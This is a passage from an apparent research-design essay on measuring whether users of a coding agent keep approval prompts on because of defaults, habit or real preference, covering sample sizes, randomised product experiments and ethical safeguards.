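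Repetition helps more if each person experiences both versions, as in the studies by Yang and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues, because each participant can then be compared with themselves. With one decision per version and a correlation of 0.5 between a person's two decisions, about 193 people in total would be enough. This design could work for testing undo, but not track records, because participants can't forget a track record they have already seen. It also suits inertia poorly, since someone who has already changed a default is no longer a good test subject.

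### Assigning settings at random in a real product

Half an hour is too short for a habit to form. A company with a coding agent could run a longer test in which a random half of new users start with approval prompts for edits inside a versioned project folder and the other half start without them. Everyone could change this setting at any time.

Suppose that after a month, 70% of those who started with prompts still had them on, and 25% of those who started without them had turned them on. This would suggest that about 25% of users want prompts enough to turn them on themselves, and another 45% keep them only because they were on at the start. The default would explain the 45%, and the other four explanations would have to account for the 25%. To test for habit, the company could then turn prompts off for both groups, tell everyone, and see whether people who had spent the month with prompts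 were more likely to turn them back on.

Random assignment also avoids two problems with the existing data. Both groups would get any new model on the same day, whereas users before and after a change of default may have different models. If the company followed everyone it assigned, including people who stopped using the agent, a change in who stays couldn't be mistaken for a change in behavior. An experiment in a large product could also detect small effects. Distinguishing 50% from 49% takes about 39,000 people per group, which is more than a laboratory could recruit.

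The main ethical problem is that some people would lose work because a computer had turned their prompts off. The company should therefore limit the test to actions it has confirmed can be undone, leave every other prompt unchanged, and stop early if the group without prompts suffers more damage. It should also tell users about the experiment and let them opt out, although a notice may draw attention to a setting they would otherwise have ignored. Yan had no access to an ethics board and ran the study without a review. The lack of review matters less for that study, a simulation that touches no real accounts, than it would for a product in which people can lose their files.

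Withholding a working undo feature from half of the users would be harder to justify than changing a default. If the company can't release the feature to everyone at once, it can choose at random who gets it first and compare them with the users still waiting.

Many users don't choose their own settings, so the company would have to exclude accounts whose employers fix them. It would also have to assign teams that share a configuration as a group, which raises the number of people needed for the same reason that repeated decisions do. The logs still wouldn't show what users believe. It would help to ask a random sample of users one short question about how many of the agent's edits they expect to be wrong, though people who have stopped paying attention to prompts may ignore that one too.
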